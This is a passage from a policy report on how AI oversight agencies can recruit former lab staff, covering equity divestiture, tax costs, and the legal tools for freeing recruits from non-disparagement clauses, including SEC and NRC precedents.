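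The tax is postponed until the official sells the new investments. It depends on the seller's cost basis, the amount tax law treats as the cost of an investment. PolicyRisk's *Sale of Property to Comply with Conflict-of-interest Requirements* explains that any gain not taxed at the original sale reduces the basis of the new investments.

To get a certificate, Dwyer would write to her agency's ethics official, giving the number of shares, how she acquired them and her commitment to sell. The ethics official would add an opinion that the sale is necessary and forward the request to the Office of Government Ethics, whose director decides. The rules in the eCFR contain several traps for someone coming from a lab:

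- The director cannot issue a certificate for property that the employee has already sold.
- It covers only capital gains. In one of the regulation's examples, a Commerce Department employee cannot get a certificate for shares acquired through options because the profit counts as ordinary income. Some lab employees will have the same problem.
- Temporary experts who serve as "special Government employees", for no more than 130 days a year, are not eligible.
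- The employee has to give up the whole conflicting interest, apart from any amount that the ethics rules exempt. For publicly traded stock, the exemption in the regulation's example is $15,000.
- Asking for a certificate does not extend the deadline for selling.

It is also unclear whether a recruit can get a certificate before starting work. The question arose in 2006, when Henry Paulson, who held a large amount of Goldman Sachs stock, was leaving the firm to become Treasury secretary. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Divestiture of Stock and Purchase of Government Bonds* (2006), a Justice Department opinion, concluded that an incoming officer can get a certificate once the president has signed their commission, even before starting work. But the opinion expressly left open what "employee" means in the same statute. Dwyer is an ordinary hire with no presidential commission, so she should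 assume she has to wait until her first day.

Even then, a certificate may take months. Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, held shares in Elon Musk's AI company xAI. He received a certificate seven months after taking the job, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* While he held the shares, the Pentagon announced two deals involving xAI, including the choice of its Grok model as one of four commercial AI tools. This does not show that the holding influenced either deal. But outsiders had little information to judge by, because xAI was a private company and there is no clear public record of what the stake was worth at the time or who bought it.

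### What each choice would cost Dwyer

The figures in this example are invented. Dwyer accepts the agency's offer on the day she leaves the lab and will start in three months. Her vested equity is worth $2 million and has a cost basis of $200,000, so selling it would bring a gain of $1.8 million. She would owe $428,400 in federal tax at a rate of 23.8% (the 20% top rate on capital gains plus a 3.8% tax on investment income), as well as state tax. The lab holds one tender offer a year, and Dwyer does not know when the next one will be.

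If the offer is equally likely to come on any date in the coming year, there is a 25% chance that it comes before she starts, when she probably can't get a certificate. There is another 25% chance that it comes in her first three months at the agency, the only period in which she could both use a certificate and meet the usual deadline, provided that the Office of Government Ethics acts in time. There is a 50% chance that it comes between three and nine months after her first day, in which case she would need an extension of up to six months.

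These odds assume she signs her ethics agreement on the day she starts. If the agency has her sign when she accepts the job, her three months will run out just as she becomes eligible for a certificate. The agency should either have her sign on her first day or write a longer period into the agreement.

| Choice | When she could do it | Cost to Dwyer | Remaining tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell in a tender offer without a certificate | At the next offer | $428,400 in tax now | None |
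| Sell in a tender offer with a certificate | At the first offer after she starts and has the certificate | No tax now; $428,400 postponed | Full stake until the sale |
| Sell back to the lab at a 20% discount, with a certificate | After she starts, if the lab agrees | $400,000 off the price; $333,200 in tax postponed | None |
| Surrender the equity | Almost at once | $2 million on paper, or $1,571,600 after the tax on a sale | None |
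| Give it to charity | When the lab consents | $2 million on paper, less perhaps $75,000 in tax savings | None |
| Keep it and accept limits on her duties | At once | Nothing now, but she bears the risk of a fall in price | Full stake |
| Keep it with a guarantee of equal access to sales | When the lab signs | Nothing now, but she bears the risk of a fall in price | Full stake, but no threat of exclusion |

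An advantage of a tender offer is that the lab does not set the price for Dwyer alone. With a certificate, she could reinvest all $2 million in an index fund and owe no tax on the gain that year. If she reinvested only $1.5 million and used the rest to buy a house, she would owe $119,000 in tax on $500,000 of gain. If she deferred the full $428,400 tax bill for ten years and could earn 5% a year on the money, the bill would be equivalent to paying about $263,000 today, so the certificate would be worth about $165,000 to her.

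The tax benefit may not justify waiting for a certificate. Suppose a tender offer comes a month before Dwyer starts at the agency. She could skip it and sell a year later with a certificate, but a fall of about 10% in the share price would wipe out the benefit, and she would spend most of her first year with a conflict of interest. If she sells early, she pays the full tax but arrives with no stake in the lab, which most agencies would prefer.

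She could sell the shares back to the lab on a date that suits the agency, and this might be the only way to finish within 90 days. But a lab that knows she has to sell can ask for a discount, and the 20% discount in the table is only a guess. If the lab pays more than the shares are worth, the excess will look like a favour to a future regulator and may count as a special payment under the two-year rule. An independent valuation, or the price from the latest tender offer, would protect both sides.

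Surrendering equity is quick and leaves no room for dispute, but few people can afford it. An agency that required it would mostly recruit people who were already rich or had left a lab too early to own much. Surrender makes sense for a holding of a few thousand dollars, where a certificate is hardly worth the paperwork.

Dwyer might prefer to give the shares to a charity. She would owe no tax on the gain and could claim a deduction, but tax law limits the deduction for such gifts to 30% of income a year, with five more years to use the excess. On a salary of $180,000, she could use only about $324,000 of a $2 million deduction. She would save more by making the gift in a year when she still had a lab salary.

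If she keeps the shares and accepts limits on her duties, most of the burden falls on the agency. Its head of testing would have to stay out of her old lab's evaluations, and probably out of some comparisons with its rivals. This might make little difference at first, because American officials usually stay off matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it, unless the agency decides that it needs them. In this example, that year ends nine months after Dwyer starts, which is also the latest date for the next tender offer. If the agency wants her to work on the old lab's first model, it cannot wait that long. It can authorise her to do so despite the one-year rule, but she would still have to deal with the shares.

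A guarantee of equal access would be the lab's written promise to let her sell on the same terms as other holders, whatever she says about the lab. It removes the threat of being shut out of sales, but she would still lose money if her report lowered the share price. The guarantee is therefore most useful alongside a planned sale, because she is most exposed while she waits to sell. A recruit in Dwyer's position would probably do best to get the guarantee before she starts, stay off work involving her old lab, apply for a certificate on her first day and sell at the next offer. If the agency needs her on that work sooner, a sale back to the lab may be worth the discount.

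### When the lab's shares are on the stock market

Much of this becomes easier once a lab goes public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Its staff still could not all sell immediately because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after the listing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the company proposed to let a group that included current and former employees sell up to 10% of its locked-up shares from the first trading day. More shares could become eligible 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date, subject to further caps and conditions.

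The last of those dates is within the usual 90 days, although some shares may stay locked up for longer. More importantly, the dates are now public, and former employees are in the same group as current ones. A company would find it much harder to exclude a single critic from a published schedule than from a private sale.

Listed shares can also lose value quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on a Wednesday and closed at $88.30 that Friday, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a drop that would have reduced a $2 million holding to about $1.58 million. Officials must also avoid insider trading. If Dwyer learned that her old lab's unreleased model had failed a test and then sold her shares, she could face prosecution, even if the agency had ordered the sale months earlier. She should therefore see no test results from the lab until she has sold.

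### What Collin Burns gave up

An appointee who gives up equity loses it immediately, but the agency can still reverse the appointment. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the American centre. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior figures had not known about his selection in advance.

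The Commerce Department gave a milder account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying that it had decided to go in a different direction. If he had not yet finished joining, as Mitchell reported, he might have been unable to get a certificate, which could affect his taxes. Ball did not say how much the stock was worth, or whether Burns had sold it, surrendered it or lost unvested shares by leaving.

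The sum may have been large. When Anthropic went public seven months later, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of nearly $44 million each, though a few very large holdings may account for much of the total.

If Dwyer surrendered her equity and lost her job after four days, she would have given up $1,571,600 after tax in exchange for about $2,800 in salary. An agency cannot rule out a political reversal, but it can avoid making the recruit bear the whole risk. It should get every approval it needs, including any from the White House, before asking her to do anything irreversible. It can also let her start with a recusal and sell her shares later, so that she would still own them if she were dismissed in the first week.

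### What a sale leaves in place

Selling the equity does not cancel Dwyer's promises to the lab or her liability for breaking them. Barnes sold her holding in 2023, but OpenAI did not tell her until 2024 that it would release her from the non-disparagement clause. In between, she had no financial interest in the company but was still formally bound not to criticise it.

Even after selling every share, Dwyer would owe her lab $500,000 if it proved that her report had broken the agreement and caused that much in damages. If the lab's release let it reclaim equity after a breach, as OpenAI's did, it might also try to recover the proceeds of the sale, though it is doubtful that it could recover money another buyer had paid her. The sale could also make a judgment against her easier to collect, because an index fund is easier to seize than units that nobody is allowed to buy.

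She would still be better off than before, because the lab would have to bring a claim that she could contest. She should also have a lawyer read the sale documents before she accepts the money, because a company can make a new release or promise of silence a condition of a tender offer.

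## Whether a national agency can make a lab free its former staff

Karen Dwyer's agency can refuse to appoint her until her old lab waives its rights. This gives the agency power only over Dwyer, and the lab can ignore the request. A strict hiring rule may even suit the lab, which could block a candidate it disliked by declining to sign and release a friendlier one within days. An agency with no other way to put pressure on labs could end up with only the staff they had approved.

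To avoid this, the agency has to impose consequences on the company if it refuses. No AI oversight body in the United States, Britain or the EU appears to have a specific power to order a lab to release former staff from a non-disparagement clause. These bodies have some weaker powers, and American securities and nuclear regulators have used stronger ones against similar clauses.

### A request from the candidate

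Under ordinary contract law, a company can waive its own rights, so Dwyer can start by asking the lab to do so. Pete Buttigieg made such a request in 2019, while running for president. He had worked for the consulting firm McKinsey from 2007 to 2010 and cited his NDA when people asked what he had done there. He asked the firm twice to release him, and when that failed, he asked publicly on a Saturday in December. McKinsey agreed that Monday, according to PBS News' *McKinsey consulting firm allows Buttigieg to release names of clients*.

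McKinsey got permission from the clients concerned before it let Buttigieg name them, and he still could not reveal confidential information when he described the work. If Dwyer knew secrets that belonged to a lab's customers, the lab would also need those customers' permission to let Dwyer disclose them, because a company can only waive its own rights.

Publicity probably made the difference, and few regulators could attract as much as a serious presidential candidate. If Dwyer signed a secrecy-of-terms clause, even a public appeal could breach it. The agency would then have to pressure the lab for her, for instance by announcing how many requests to free former staff each lab had refused.

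### A public commitment by the lab

A lab can also promise in advance not to use these terms. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), in which they asked companies to commit to four principles. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that William Saunders, a signatory, traced the principles to OpenAI's NDAs and its firing of his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner.

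Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", or retaliate against such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The second would have the company provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The third would let current and former staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. The fourth would protect people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

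The first principle suits Dwyer better than most whistleblower laws do. The signatories pointed out that those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Dwyer's finding about computer intrusions plainly concerns risk, even if her old lab broke no law. The principle would probably also apply if the lab excluded her from a tender offer because of that finding. It might not cover a report that the lab had exaggerated how well its model writes software.

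OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. It had dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers two weeks earlier. Anthropic's promise not to enforce old agreements against people who raise safety concerns comes close to the first principle. Google's assurance about former staff became public only during the DeepMind dispute in 2026. No leading lab appears to have adopted all four principles.

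A promise on a company's website is usually not a contract with its former employees. Like OpenAI's emails that stated only an intention not to enforce, it gives Dwyer little protection once the lab changes its mind, and a new owner might not feel obliged to honour it. The agency can still ask the lab to repeat the promise in a signed waiver. A lab that has publicly renounced these clauses would find it awkward to refuse.

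### Conditions in agreements, licences and contracts

An agency that offers something a lab wants can ask for a waiver in return. The American centre, for example, tests models under voluntary agreements, and could add a term in which the lab waives its rights against anyone who joins the centre's staff. The waiver would cover future recruits as well as current staff, and nobody would have to reveal who had signed which agreement. The term should let the staff enforce it themselves. A 1999 English statute allows this if the contract expressly provides for it, and American courts apply a similar doctrine to people a contract is meant to benefit.

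The weakness of this demand is that a lab can give up the testing agreement instead of freeing its former staff. Developers gain goodwill and expert testing from these agreements, but an agency with no legal right to see a model probably needs them more than developers do. The agency would be worse off if it lost access to a new model over one employee's contract. The demand would be more credible if the American and British bodies both made it, since a lab that refused would then have to give up both relationships.

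Governments have more leverage as customers. Since 2017, a standard clause in American federal contracts has barred contractors from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. Contractors must also tell current employees that any older, conflicting terms no longer apply. A department that buys a lab's models could ask for a similar clause covering former staff who become officials. The existing clause would not help Dwyer much, because it covers only misconduct connected with the contract and does not require contractors to notify former employees.

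An agency would have the most leverage over a lab if the lab could not lawfully operate without a licence from the agency. But the United States, Britain and the EU do not require a general licence to develop or release an advanced model. Nuclear companies do need licences, and the American nuclear regulator has used its licensing power against contracts that silence people.

### The securities regulator's rule

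One rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already applies to AI labs, although the SEC does not license them. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that included rewards for people who report securities violations, and the SEC (2011) adopted rules to run the programme. One of them, Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to hinder a person who wants to contact SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. A company can break the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against that person. The current text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, makes an exception for certain information connected with lawyers' work for their clients.

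The SEC first used the rule against restrictive wording in 2015. KBR, an engineering company in Houston, asked witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a confidentiality statement, which said they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without permission from the company's law department. In its order, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the SEC acknowledged that it knew of nobody the statement had kept from contacting it, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. It penalised KBR anyway, because the wording itself discouraged people from reporting. KBR had used the form since before the rule existed, but still had to change it afterwards. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

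Under the KBR approach, a company can break the rule just by asking people to sign, so the agency does not have to find a former employee who stayed silent and prove why. This removes the defence labs are most likely to offer, which is that they never enforced the terms, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it stressed that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

KBR also added a paragraph to its statement permitting employees to report possible violations of federal law to any government agency or to Congress, without asking the law department first or telling the company afterwards. OpenAI's old release, by contrast, required signers to notify its human resources department if they received a valid order to disclose information.

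The SEC has enforced the rule unevenly. It brought a wave of cases in 2016 and none in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan’s ‘Eye-Opening’ Penalty Signals SEC Whistleblower Focus*. The hedge fund D.E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million in 2023. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC imposed an $18 million penalty on the bank J.P. Morgan, which it called the largest on record for a violation of this rule alone (SEC, 2024). The bank had restricted its customers, not its employees. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* describes settlements in September 2024 that together totalled more than $3 million. The SEC has also penalised terms that let people give confidential information to an agency only when a law or court order requires it.

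Enforcement slowed again under the Trump administration. In March 2026, Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) told corporate clients that the SEC had put less emphasis on such cases, though the law firm still advised them to check their severance agreements. Two months later the SEC penalised the shoe retailer Foot Locker, its first such action under its chair, Paul Atkins, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

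Foot Locker's agreements allowed departing staff to take part in government investigations but made them give up any reward for doing so. About 148 people signed them between 2020 and 2024. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) again records no known attempt to enforce the clause and nobody who declined to report because of it. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it, but overlooked some templates for another three months. A lab that announces a reform could easily make the same mistake.

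The penalty was $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) described as a large drop from many earlier cases. If 500 people signed OpenAI's agreements, as the canaries post estimated, the penalty at that rate would be about $500,000. That is a quarter of what Dwyer alone has at stake, and a rich company could treat it as a minor expense.

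### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

Private companies must obey the rule too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, agreed to pay $225,000 over severance terms much like Foot Locker's (SEC, 2023). OpenAI was also private when one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about it in 2024. Their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared the letter with the Associated Press (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

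Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists the four violations the lawyers alleged. According to the complaint, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint also alleged that employees had to keep the agreements secret and give up rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

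The complaint's exhibits are not public, so it is hard to judge how well each allegation fits each contract. The exit release that Vox published let signers take part in investigations by state or federal agencies, so OpenAI could have contested the first allegation for that document. The allegation about rewards looks stronger, because the SEC penalised Foot Locker for taking the rewards away even though its agreements had a similar exception for investigations.

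The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper one and make it notify past and current employees of their rights. They also wanted companies to tell those employees that the improper terms were void, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, Legal Dive reported.

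Members of Congress also pressed OpenAI. Grassley (2024) asked whether it had changed its agreements, how often employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had granted that permission. A truthful answer would have shown how the consent requirement worked in practice. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked whether federal intervention would be necessary (Orrick, *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses*, 2024).

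The SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint, and it appears to have brought no public case against OpenAI over these agreements. It may have reviewed them and closed the matter quietly because OpenAI had already dropped the most criticised clause. The usual time limit for civil penalties is five years, so the SEC could still bring a case until 2029 over agreements signed in May 2024.

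### The nuclear regulator's rule

Joseph Macktal was an electrical foreman at Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant under construction near Glen Rose, Texas. He raised safety concerns about its two reactors and filed a complaint with the Labor Department. In January 1987 the builder, Brown & Root, settled with him for $35,000, which also had to cover his legal fees. In return, the agreement restricted his freedom to testify about the plant. Brown & Root later became part of KBR, the company involved in the other main American precedent.

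The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, did not at first object when a contractor bought a whistle-blower's silence. In December 1988 its commissioners found that the settlement violated neither federal law nor their own regulations, according to The Washington Post's *NRC did not object to contractor buying whistle-blower's silence* (1989). By the following spring a Senate subcommittee was investigating that settlement and a second one at the same plant. In late April the NRC warned plant operators that such agreements were "not acceptable". It also told companies to report any similar restrictions by the end of July (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workers paid not to testify* (1989)).

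Senator John Breaux told reporters that the Macktal agreement became known only after the NRC's licensing board ended its hearings on the plant. The board therefore finished taking evidence without knowing that a company had paid a witness to stay away. An AI agency runs the same risk if it does not know what its recruits or informants have signed.

The companies defended the settlements. A spokesman named Fiorelli told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (*Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts*, 1989) that the restrictions were "really very narrow" and had nothing to do with safety. He noted that Macktal had used his right to raise concerns and had not challenged the agreement until more than a year after he stopped working for the company. Macktal claimed that he had never signed it. Senate staff said that settlements with 11 other workers totaled $5.5 million, which the company would neither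 confirm nor deny.

Fiorelli was right that Macktal had already told the NRC a good deal. But a worker from the site wrote in a statement filed with the commission that he had held back other safety concerns because of a secret settlement, even though its drafters considered the restriction narrow.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bans any term in an agreement affecting employment that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity, which includes giving the NRC information. The ban for reactors is in 10 CFR 50.7(f), and the current rules for new reactors in the eCFR contain the same ban. The NRC proposed it in July 1989, received 43 comments and published the final rule the following March, according to the docket for the NRC's *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989). One commissioner, Roberts, voted against it,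 though he said at the NRC meeting that he still wanted the commission to have all relevant safety information.

The NRC went from seeing no violation to having a rule in only 15 months, mainly because it already had the powers it needed. In 1978 Congress had banned nuclear employers from punishing staff who contacted the regulator, and in 1982 the NRC had written that protection into its own regulations. It could also penalise a licensed company or suspend its licence. An AI centre that only tests models with the developer's consent could not do the same.

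The labor secretary struck the restriction on testimony from the settlement and approved the rest. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the secretary had to accept or reject the settlement as a whole unless both sides agreed to the change. If an agency got Dwyer's entire exit agreement cancelled, she might lose the equity she had signed to keep. Any new law should therefore void only the offending term and expressly preserve whatever the signer received.

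### Whether informants' rules protect officials

Congress and the two commissions wrote these rules for people who bring information to a regulator, but Dwyer works at one, and much of her job is to share information outside the agency.

The SEC's rule protects "an individual", which includes a government official. If Dwyer learns that her old lab misled investors about a model's safety, she can report it to the SEC, and the lab may not use her contract to stop her. A colleague who left a lab to work at the SEC would have a further argument, because a memo about a possible violation is itself a communication with SEC staff. But the rule does not cover communications with any other agency, so it does not protect Dwyer's memo to her own superiors or her published evaluation.

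The nuclear rule, the NRC's *Employee protection*, covers more subjects because it protects information about potential violations "or other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities". If an AI agency had a rule with equivalent wording, Dwyer could tell it about weak safety testing without claiming that anyone had broken the law. But the rule uses the word "employee", and the NRC wrote it for people who work for plant operators and their contractors. Someone who had left to become an inspector would therefore have to argue that the clause was unlawful when they signed it.

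Even that argument would not free an inspector to publish. Suppose Dwyer's lab added KBR's amended paragraph to every contract it had made. Former staff could then report violations to any government agency, and the lab would comply with the SEC's rule. But its non-disparagement clause would still cover a public report that criticises a model. An agency that copied either rule would get better informants, but its own evaluators would still risk claims under their old contracts if they published criticism.

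A new rule could easily close the gap by forbidding a developer to make, keep or enforce any term that restricts a current or former worker "in performing official duties for an oversight agency, including publishing its findings". The rule should also cover equity, because a lab can exclude someone from a share sale without enforcing any clause.

### Orders to amend contracts and notify signers

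Former employees may not learn that restrictive terms have been banned unless someone tells them. KBR therefore agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed its statement since August 2011, send them a copy of the SEC's order, and explain that they did not need permission to report violations. It also had to certify that it had done so and provide supporting documents, and the SEC could ask for more proof.

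Dwyer's agency would want all of this from her old lab. OpenAI's release emails in 2024 missed some former staff, and outsiders could not tell which ones. If OpenAI had given a government agency a certified list of recipients, officials could at least have checked whether a particular recruit was on it.

KBR's undertaking referred only to "employees", so the company might have left out people who had resigned. Monolith did notify former employees, and the SEC took this into account when it set the penalty. The Foot Locker order does not require the company to write to past signers, although everyone who signed those agreements was leaving the company. An agency should insist that a lab notify its former staff, because they are the people the agency is likely to hire.

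After the KBR case, the head of the SEC's whistleblower office urged other employers to amend their "existing and historical agreements", according to the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015). He could only urge them, because an agency needs a violation before it can issue an order. KBR accepted its duties in a settlement. A company that refused to settle could fight the case for years, and the recruit who needed the waiver would probably have taken another job by then.

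### A statute that voids the clauses

A legislature can release all former staff from these terms at once, without waiting for companies to agree or regulators to bring cases. Congress did something similar in the Speak Out Act of 2022, which bars courts from enforcing an NDA or non-disparagement clause in a sexual assault or harassment dispute if the person signed it before the dispute arose. The Act applies to claims filed after its enactment, even if the contract is older.

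California has gone further with noncompete agreements. A law that took effect in January 2024 gave companies until 14 February to write to current staff, and to former staff employed after January 2022, telling them that such clauses were void. A law on AI contracts could require the same kind of letter, so that signers learn they are free of the terms.

That precedent is imperfect because California courts already refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, so the companies lost little. A state that cancelled valid non-disparagement clauses could face a challenge under the US Constitution's Contracts Clause, which limits state interference with existing contracts. The state would have a good defence if its law served an important public purpose and went no further than necessary. The Contracts Clause does not restrict Congress, which has more freedom to change existing contracts, and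 the British Parliament has even more.

Private arbitration and unexplained exclusions from share sales could still defeat a statute in practice. The law should therefore bind arbitrators where it can and make the company prove it had a legitimate reason for excluding an official from a sale.

### What companies can reasonably keep

Companies have a strong case for keeping their confidentiality terms. The Right to Warn signatories, who wanted more freedom to criticise, accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* complained that the KBR order left companies unsure how to protect confidential and privileged information. KBR's form also had a sensible purpose, because an internal investigation works badly if witnesses compare accounts. The amended version kept that purpose and removed only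 the barrier to reporting, so the conflict between confidentiality and reporting is often easier to resolve than companies fear.

Settlements are a harder case because a company that pays a departing employee wants the dispute to end, and it may offer less money if it can't buy silence. This could hurt workers who would gladly stay silent in exchange for the money. The argument applies to Meta's payment to Sarah Wynn-Williams, but hardly to OpenAI's exit release, which offered people nothing new in return.

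A lab may also worry that someone it dismissed will use a government job to retaliate. That can happen, but an agency can deal with it by keeping the person off certain cases and having colleagues review the findings. The lab can respond to a report publicly or complain to the agency's head. A non-disparagement clause would suppress fair criticism as well as unfair criticism.

A limited release would meet most of these objections. The lab would let Dwyer speak freely in her official role but still keep its trade secrets and legal advice confidential, and perhaps keep its right to object if she wrote a hostile memoir. An agency that asks only for what it needs is also more likely to persuade a legislature to help.

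### What each body can do today

| Body | Available now | Needs new law |
|---|---|---|
| American centre | A waiver term in voluntary testing agreements; referrals to the SEC | Its own rule against restrictive clauses, with orders and penalties |
| UK institute | A waiver term in testing agreements; pressure through government contracts | A rule or statute covering official speech |
| EU AI Office | Pressure on companies that signed the EU's code of practice; fines for breaches of the AI Act | A ban on terms that restrict officials |
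| California | Court action by the attorney general against unlawful contract terms | Protection for former staff who become officials |

The American centre has the least power of its own. It can put a waiver in its testing agreements and help recruits to ask for one, but it cannot make rules for labs or penalise them. If it finds a contract that discourages reports of securities violations, it can tell the SEC. Such referrals became more relevant when Anthropic listed its shares, because a public company makes many more statements to investors that could prove misleading.

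The British institute is in a similar position, but other British regulators show what it could do if it had legal powers. The Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it supervises to state in settlement agreements that nothing in them prevents a protected disclosure. The regulator for English solicitors has warned lawyers not to draft NDAs that stop people reporting misconduct to regulators, and that warning can already apply to a lawyer who writes contracts for a lab. Britain also has a particular opportunity to act because Google DeepMind has lifelong clauses in its contracts with staff in London. The government is already preparing legislation on NDAs and could add a section on officials.

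The EU AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules. None of those rules deals with promises of silence by former staff, but the accompanying code of practice treats not retaliating against people who give authorities information about serious risks as a sign of a healthy safety culture. The code counts legal action as retaliation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, so if one of them sued a former employee for warning the AI Office, it would undermine its own evidence that it follows the code. But the code refers to information that people acquired through their work for the company, so it does not clearly cover what an official later learns from the office's own tests.

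California can do the most under existing law. SB 53 and the state's labour code forbid some clauses that keep employees from contacting the government. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and the court could order a company to correct its contracts and write to the people who signed them. Many leading labs are headquartered in the state, so one order could free staff who now live elsewhere. The attorney general would still have to show that a clause broke the law, which is difficult if the clause restricts only an official's published criticism.

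The most convenient federal option may be to amend the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill whose supporters include the Government Accountability Project and Encode AI, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The sponsors could add a sentence or two extending the bill's protection for former employees to official duties, but they would also need to give an agency the power to make companies notify everyone who had signed the terms.

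## Whether an intergovernmental agency could do the same

Suppose Karen Dwyer joins an international AI agency in Vienna instead of a national one. California law still governs her contract with her old lab, and the lab still keeps the records that list her equity units. The agency has authority over its staff and claims on the states that founded it, but no authority over a private company in San Francisco. It can refuse to hire her without a waiver from the lab, and it can protect her from lawsuits better than most national agencies could. But it can't make the lab release her or leave her equity alone until its member states pass laws that allow it to.

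People who propose such an agency often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material under agreements with governments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists common objections to the comparison, including the prominent role of non-state actors in AI. That objection is especially strong here because Dwyer made her promise to a company.

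### What the IAEA requires of its staff

Under Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute, staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency". Dwyer's non-disparagement clause is not an instruction in the ordinary sense, because she agreed to it before she joined and the lab need not tell her anything about a particular evaluation. A letter from the lab's lawyers demanding a softer report would be much closer to an instruction, and she would have to disregard it.

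The clause conflicts more clearly with the oath in the IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975). Staff swear to regulate their conduct "with the interests of the Agency only in view", and an evaluator who tones down a finding to keep a promise to a company serves another interest. The revised *Statut du personnel de l'Agence* (2002) keeps this oath. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Staff Rules* go further. They put loyalty to the agency above a staff member's "other interests and ties" and require independence from any outside person or entity.

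These rules bind Dwyer but not the lab, which never accepted them. If her oath requires her to publish and her contract forbids it, she has to break one of them. The IAEA Statute also commits member states not to try to influence staff, so the American government could not properly press her to spare an American lab, but the lab has made no such commitment.

The Statute's rule on industrial secrets covers only those that staff learn through their official duties, so what Dwyer learned at the lab is still covered by her old NDA. But if the lab let her describe a training method to her colleagues, they would learn it through their official duties and would have to protect it, even after leaving the agency. The agency could offer the lab this protection in return for waiving its rights over her official speech. The regulations also require "reserve and tact" and bar public statements that cast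 doubt on a staff member's impartiality, so a lab that agreed to the waiver would run little risk of Dwyer attacking it in newspaper columns while she held the job.

An AI agency might depend less on what recruits remember. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement under which developers would report large training runs, including their code and data, to an international technical body. An agency with that access could learn directly from the lab much of what Dwyer knows, but she would still need to be free to criticise the lab.

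### Demanding a waiver before appointment

Under rules like the IAEA's, the agency could insist on a waiver from the lab. The Director General appoints the staff, and a letter of appointment may contain special conditions for exceptional circumstances. A lifelong promise not to criticise a company the agency inspects should count as one. If the agency expected to recruit regularly from labs, its governing board would do better to adopt a general rule on waivers. The letter can also list extra grounds for ending a fixed-term appointment, so it could let the agency end Dwyer's if the lab later withdrew the waiver.

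The Director General can dismiss someone who deliberately withheld a fact they had to disclose, if that fact would have prevented their appointment. Unless the agency had asked about secret agreements, it is unclear whether one would count as such a fact.

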